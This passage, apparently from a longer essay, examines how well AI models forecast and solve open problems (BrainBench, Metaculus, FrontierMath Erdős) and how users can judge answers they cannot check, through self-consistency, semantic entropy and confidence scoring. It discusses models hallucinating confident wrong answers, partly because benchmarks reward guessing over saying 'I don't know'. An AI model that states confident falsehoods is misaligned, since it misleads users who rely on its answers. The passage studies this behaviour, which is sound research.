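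Forecasting companies run a version of this test on recent events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they give their systems snapshots of past data and rerun old questions to see which instructions work best. But restricting the documents a system can read doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If a company asks about an April election and supplies only news from before April, a model trained on data through June may already have learned the result.

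### Predicting neuroscience results

Every language model's training data has a cutoff date, so researchers can also test an ordinary model on results published later. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such test, called BrainBench. Each item pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with an altered version that reports a different finding, and the test-taker must pick the original.

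*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model write anything. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. In one example, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model is counted as choosing the original. The paper uses the difference between the two perplexities as the model's confidence.

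The models averaged 81% correct and human neuroscientists 63%. Guessing would give 50%. BrainGPT, which Luo and colleagues had trained further on neuroscience papers, scored even higher than the other models. Like the neuroscientists, the models were right more often when they were confident.

The original abstracts were public, so a model might have seen one in training, perhaps as a preprint. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing how predictable each text was to the model with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found none. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model may still have read about the same finding in other words.

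An abstract's opening sentences can leak the result more subtly, because the authors know the result when they write them and choose the background to fit it. Suppose authors begin by writing that sleep strengthens memory, then introduce a protein that increases during sleep. A reader can guess that blocking the protein harmed memory, because authors who had found no effect would probably have introduced the study differently.

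BrainBench therefore tests, in part, whether a model can use a better-informed author's wording to infer what she knows. That makes the test less like predicting a result before anyone has run the experiment. The comparison with neuroscientists is fair because they saw the same hints, but the model and the neuroscientists might both score lower with only a description of the planned experiment. Choosing between two findings is also easier than proposing one.

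The models may have made their choices without following the scientists' reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and these also did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't need text to have the structure of human language. On that view, a model could favour the true finding because that finding fits patterns across thousands of papers, without representing what any one author had in mind. This would be closer to Cunningham's interpolation than to imitating an expert.

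### Forecasting competitions

Nobody can have published the answer to a question about the future. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, gives this as a reason for testing AI systems on open questions. A system can still have access to other people's estimates, since prices on prediction markets such as Kalshi are public. A system that repeats a market price may be accurate without having done any forecasting itself.

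On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions that included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. Forecasters earned the most points by keeping their forecasts close to the outcome for the longest time.

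Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours, by his own estimate, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. It beat systems from four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. But as Hindustan Times points out, the people who enter these competitions are not necessarily the best forecasters, and a four-month contest does not test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

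Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
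| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so adding the weaker systems made the forecasts considerably worse, much as a vote fails when many voters share an error.

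Some developers have also made money. FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September, and a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. The second result is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but it is poor evidence of skill on its own, because a few of the many traders who take large risks will do extremely well by luck.

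Even a winning forecast differs from the answer a better-informed speaker would give. In September, anyone could look up that month's Brent crude price, but in June the best available answer was a probability distribution over possible prices, as with the ten possible melting points.

Forecasting systems get much of their information by searching for it, and the model does not have that information beforehand. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a typical system as a leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. For one Cup question, a system from the company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. According to Telling the Future, the system's main advantage is this research, which takes it half an hour and might take a person a week.

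### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and more than half of those in the best-known catalogue were still open in August 2026. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. He had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but the better-informed speakers were the mathematicians who wrote those papers.

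Announcements like this one also leave out the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much help people gave.

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom therefore fixed the list in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

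They also guarded against leaked solutions. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that no model evaluated by the end of October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the 68 problems had been solved. A model could still have recombined published ideas, as human mathematicians do, but it could not have copied a finished solution.

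A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Two of the five solutions are directly relevant to whether a model is predicting an expert's answer. The oldest problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

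The other is about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points always differ. Suppose any finite part of the network needs only two colours after a few links are removed, and the number of links to remove grows very slowly with the size of the part. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network might still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours always suffice.

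A model that imitated Erdős would have been wrong about both. Astra could not have been imitating a mathematician who already had the proof, because there was none. The answers followed from accepted mathematics, so they were derivable knowledge, and the hard part was deriving them.

The 3% score may understate what a model can work out, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The score is also out of date. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That total combines solutions found within the benchmark's fixed budget, such as Astra's first two, with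 others found outside it, so it doesn't show how often a model would succeed within the budget.

### A disputed enzyme

Leaks are harder to exclude when a discovery comes from ordinary research. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputes how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

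Those findings could have reached the model that made the discovery through later training or through the prompts of the people running the project. If they did, the better-informed speaker was part of the process, and Claude may have passed on or extended what the group had told it. But typing something into a chatbot does not by itself make it available in another conversation. Settling this would require dated records of what the Copenhagen group shared and of everything the model had when it made its proposal. The Erdős run avoided most of this difficulty because the problems, tools and papers were fixed beforehand.

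### How much of the success is text prediction

BrainBench comes closest to testing prediction alone, since the model only assigns probabilities to two existing texts. The forecasting systems and Astra rely on much more than prediction, because their underlying models are trained with rewards as well as on text and write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In the Erdős run, each model could also run programs, use a computer algebra system and hand parts of the work to copies of itself.

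With a proof checker, a model can succeed even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being right, a single attempt will almost certainly be wrong, but 500 independent attempts will include a correct proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker can identify it. More attempts don't help with the melting point that the chemist measured yesterday, because the only way to check the answer is to look in her notebook.

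The tools can't fully explain Astra's results, because the other four models had the same tools and solved nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom also mention an earlier benchmark on which a basic agent with few tools was as accurate as one with the more elaborate agent program and the collection of papers. Something about Astra itself mattered, but we can't tell from the run whether it was what Astra learned from predicting text, its reward training or the way it reasons. To find out, researchers would have to give a base model and its post-trained versions the same problems, tools and budget, and none of the models in the run was a base model.

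## How a user can judge an answer that cannot yet be checked

A computer could check Astra's proofs, but most answers can't be checked that way. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a new compound usually has to decide whether to believe the answer before anything can confirm it.

People face the same problem with human experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

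### Arguments, credentials and interests

Goldman calls an expert's statement exoteric if a novice can judge whether it is true, and esoteric if he can't. If a chemist calculates the heat of a reaction from published tables, a novice can look up the figures and redo the arithmetic. This gives him a reason to believe the result, whether it came from a chemist or a model.

A novice can't check most of an expert's premises, so the novice has to judge by how the expert argues. Goldman suggests that an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who answers none. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject. Even rebuttals are weak evidence when they come from a model, because it can produce one to almost any objection within seconds. A user can test this by asking the model to argue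 for a different answer. If it defends 143 °C as well as it defended 146 °C, its arguments are no reason to prefer either.

A person's credentials are useful because somebody examined her before issuing them. A user who writes "You are an expert chemist" gives the model a title without any examination. A model's score on a chemistry exam is closer to a real credential, but it covers only questions whose answers somebody already knew.

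Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs to show that financial interests can bias experts. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model has no financial interests of its own, but its developer sells access to it and often publishes its test scores. A user can therefore give more weight to scores from an independent evaluator.

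### Whether a model's word counts for anything

Goldman describes Tyler Burge's view that people need no special evidence to accept what someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley holds a similar view, partly because other people resemble oneself. Goldman suggests that children may also learn to trust speech from experience, since the adults around them mostly talk about things they can see.

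These reasons are weaker for a language model, which resembles the user less than another person does and writes about instrument readings without having taken any. In one of Goldman's examples, a man resting in his parked car with his eyes closed hears a voice describing the make and colour of each passing car. He has reason to believe the voice until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Similarly, a user who asks for the chemist's unpublished melting point can discover that the model had no way to know it by asking how the number could have reached the model, which requires no chemistry.

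Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model never vouches for its output. A person who asserts something takes on a commitment, because others can challenge her, demand reasons and hold her responsible. A model takes on no commitments, so on this account only people can decide whether its output is correct and answer for using it. Fenoglio thinks greater capability would not change this, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

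This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is likely to be true. People rely on a thermometer, which also makes no commitments, because its readings have usually been right.

### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can collect one because anyone may later be able to judge a statement that only experts can judge today. Only someone trained in astronomy can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves.

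This test works better for models than for people, because a user can ask a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon. The questions have to resemble the one he cares about. If a model gives the right melting point for 95 of 100 compounds in an old handbook, it has probably memorized them, and the result is a poor guide to how it will do on a new compound. A better test would use compounds first described after the model's training data ends, with search turned off. If the model comes within two degrees on 40 of 50, the user can expect roughly that success rate on similar compounds. He will have to repeat the test when the developer replaces the model.

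### Asking the same question twenty times

The remaining test is agreement, but Goldman warns against simply counting the experts who agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. In general, a second expert's agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when he is wrong.

The same rule applies to a second answer from the same model. Suppose the first answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the model repeats right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, a matching second answer raises that chance to 90%. If it also repeats wrong answers 90% of the time, a match leaves the chance at 50%.

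When a model is purely guessing, its wrong answers vary from one reply to the next. For the compound that melts somewhere between 141 and 150 °C, any single reply gives one value and sounds certain, but twenty replies will contain about nine different values on average. The user should use an ordinary sampling temperature and start a new conversation each time. If the user asks again in the same conversation, the model's first guess is part of the context and may look like evidence, as in the prize-or-frog game.

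Disagreement is harder to measure when the answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They drew ten answers to each question and put two in the same group if each implied the other, which a second language model can judge. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculated

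semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is a group's share of the total probability. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same, and 2.30 if there are ten equally likely meanings. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text.

One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. LLaMA 2's answers included blocking a growth pathway, shaping the cell's internal skeleton and suppressing the exchange of DNA between chromosomes. Each answer sounded authoritative on its own, but the high entropy showed that the model was guessing. The method can also raise false alarms, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

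Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and question sets, on the same scale as the Alice and Bob probes, where guessing scores 0.5. A version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. The models tested are now old. The researchers' blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

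### When all the answers share a mistake

Farquhar and his co-authors designed the method to detect arbitrary errors and say that it doesn't help with consistent ones. If a model has learned a popular misconception, its samples will agree on it, just as three mistaken speakers could outvote the one who knew the answer.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where it scored only 0.58. Probes on the models' activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92, so the activations contained better information about the models' errors than the sampled answers did. Users of commercial assistants generally can't run such probes.

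Agreement among a model's answers can also mislead on hard questions that involve no popular misconception. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students drew sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the sets, at least 40 answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding then repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, and the larger model's answers again agreed more often but were no more accurate.

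Asking another company's model may not provide an independent second opinion. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and, unlike many newer models, does not reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of such reasoning on Qwen3, which can run with or without it using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

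The models were also wrong less often when they reasoned. Majority voting helped about as much as before, once Althoubi accounted for how little room was left to improve. So a user has more reason to believe a reasoning model's answer, but if it is wrong, asking again is less likely to expose the mistake.

Changing a question can reveal some errors that repeating it misses. Althoubi notes that when Ding shuffled the answer options, the share of correct majority answers fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement had come from an option's position rather than its content. A user who reorders the options and gets the same answer has at least ruled out position as the reason for it.

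### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. Farquhar and his co-authors tested a version of this method, which scored 0.70, lower than semantic entropy. It seemed to improve with model size, and they suggested it might become more competitive for very capable, honest models on subjects those models understand well.

Later comparisons disagree about whether agreement between samples or stated confidence is the better signal. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared signals on a DeepSeek model and a version of Claude Sonnet, and the weakest was whether three more samples supported the answer. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of the nine DeepSeek errors it examined and two of the eight Sonnet errors, including a false claim about where ambulances originated.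 In Ding's data, agreement predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence, but with only 50 questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

Stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. In the DeepSeek and Sonnet experiments, the answers stayed fixed while the request for a probability changed. Rewording the request moved the stated probability across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

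The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are no more dependable. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer suggested that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tried giving confident answers more weight in the vote, but this was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of methods, models and question sets.

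A user can still learn from a model's stated probabilities by recording how often its answers turn out to be right, as he might with a forecaster. If a model assigns 90% to its answers on 100 questions from the user's field and 70 turn out to be right, he can read its next "90%" in that field as about 70%. For the chemist's new compound, this helps only if the record includes other unpublished compounds.

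### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit more often that they lack an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher, and state more falsehoods, than an otherwise identical model that declines. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

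They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

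| Chance of being right | Average score, t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and his co-authors want the threshold included in the question, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how cautiously it answers. They also want the main tests that developers compete on to use this scoring, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

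The explanation of why hallucinations persist rests on this argument and the survey of ten tests, not on an experiment. Public tests also differ from the rewards developers use in training, although a developer that wants high scores has a reason to make them similar. The Llama 2 experiment supports the mechanism on a small scale, since the model learned to decline once declining was penalized less than a mistake.

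The scoring also can't correct an overconfident model. A model that assigns 95% probability to a misconception will state it even at a threshold of 0.9. Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are not the only possible answers. For example, the range "between 141 and 150 °C" is true and may be all that a user needs.

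Users can write in a prompt that the model should answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold, but a model that has not learned to follow such an instruction may ignore it. DeepSeek-V3 did this when told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

A high threshold is a drawback when the user can check the answer himself, because it discourages guesses that are unlikely to be right but would do no harm. If a user asks for two primes whose product is 10,403, he can multiply whatever pair the model gives him. Checking a wrong pair takes a few seconds, so he should want the model to guess even if it has only a 5% chance of being right.

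Goldman describes the same situation with experts who repair things. Someone who knows nothing about engines can't say which repair his car needs, but he can tell afterwards whether it runs. When there are thousands of possible repairs, a mechanic is unlikely to find the right one by luck. Medical treatments are harder to check because some patients recover without them, so one has to compare treated patients with untreated ones.

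How easy an answer is to check also depends on what it claims. In the Erdős problem about sums, anyone can confirm that the subsets of 3, 5, 6, 7 all have different sums by adding up each of the 16 subsets. A claim about sets of every size can't be checked case by case, so the user needs a proof.

A novice reading an ordinary written proof may be unable to tell a sound step from a plausible one. A formal proof in a language such as Lean avoids this problem, because a program checks every step. It then doesn't matter whether the proof came from a famous mathematician, a language model or a model imitating that mathematician, or how many earlier attempts failed. The user, or a mathematician he trusts, still has to read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure they match what he meant to ask, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement will also pass. The statement and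 definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and the program can check the rest even when it is more than a million lines long.
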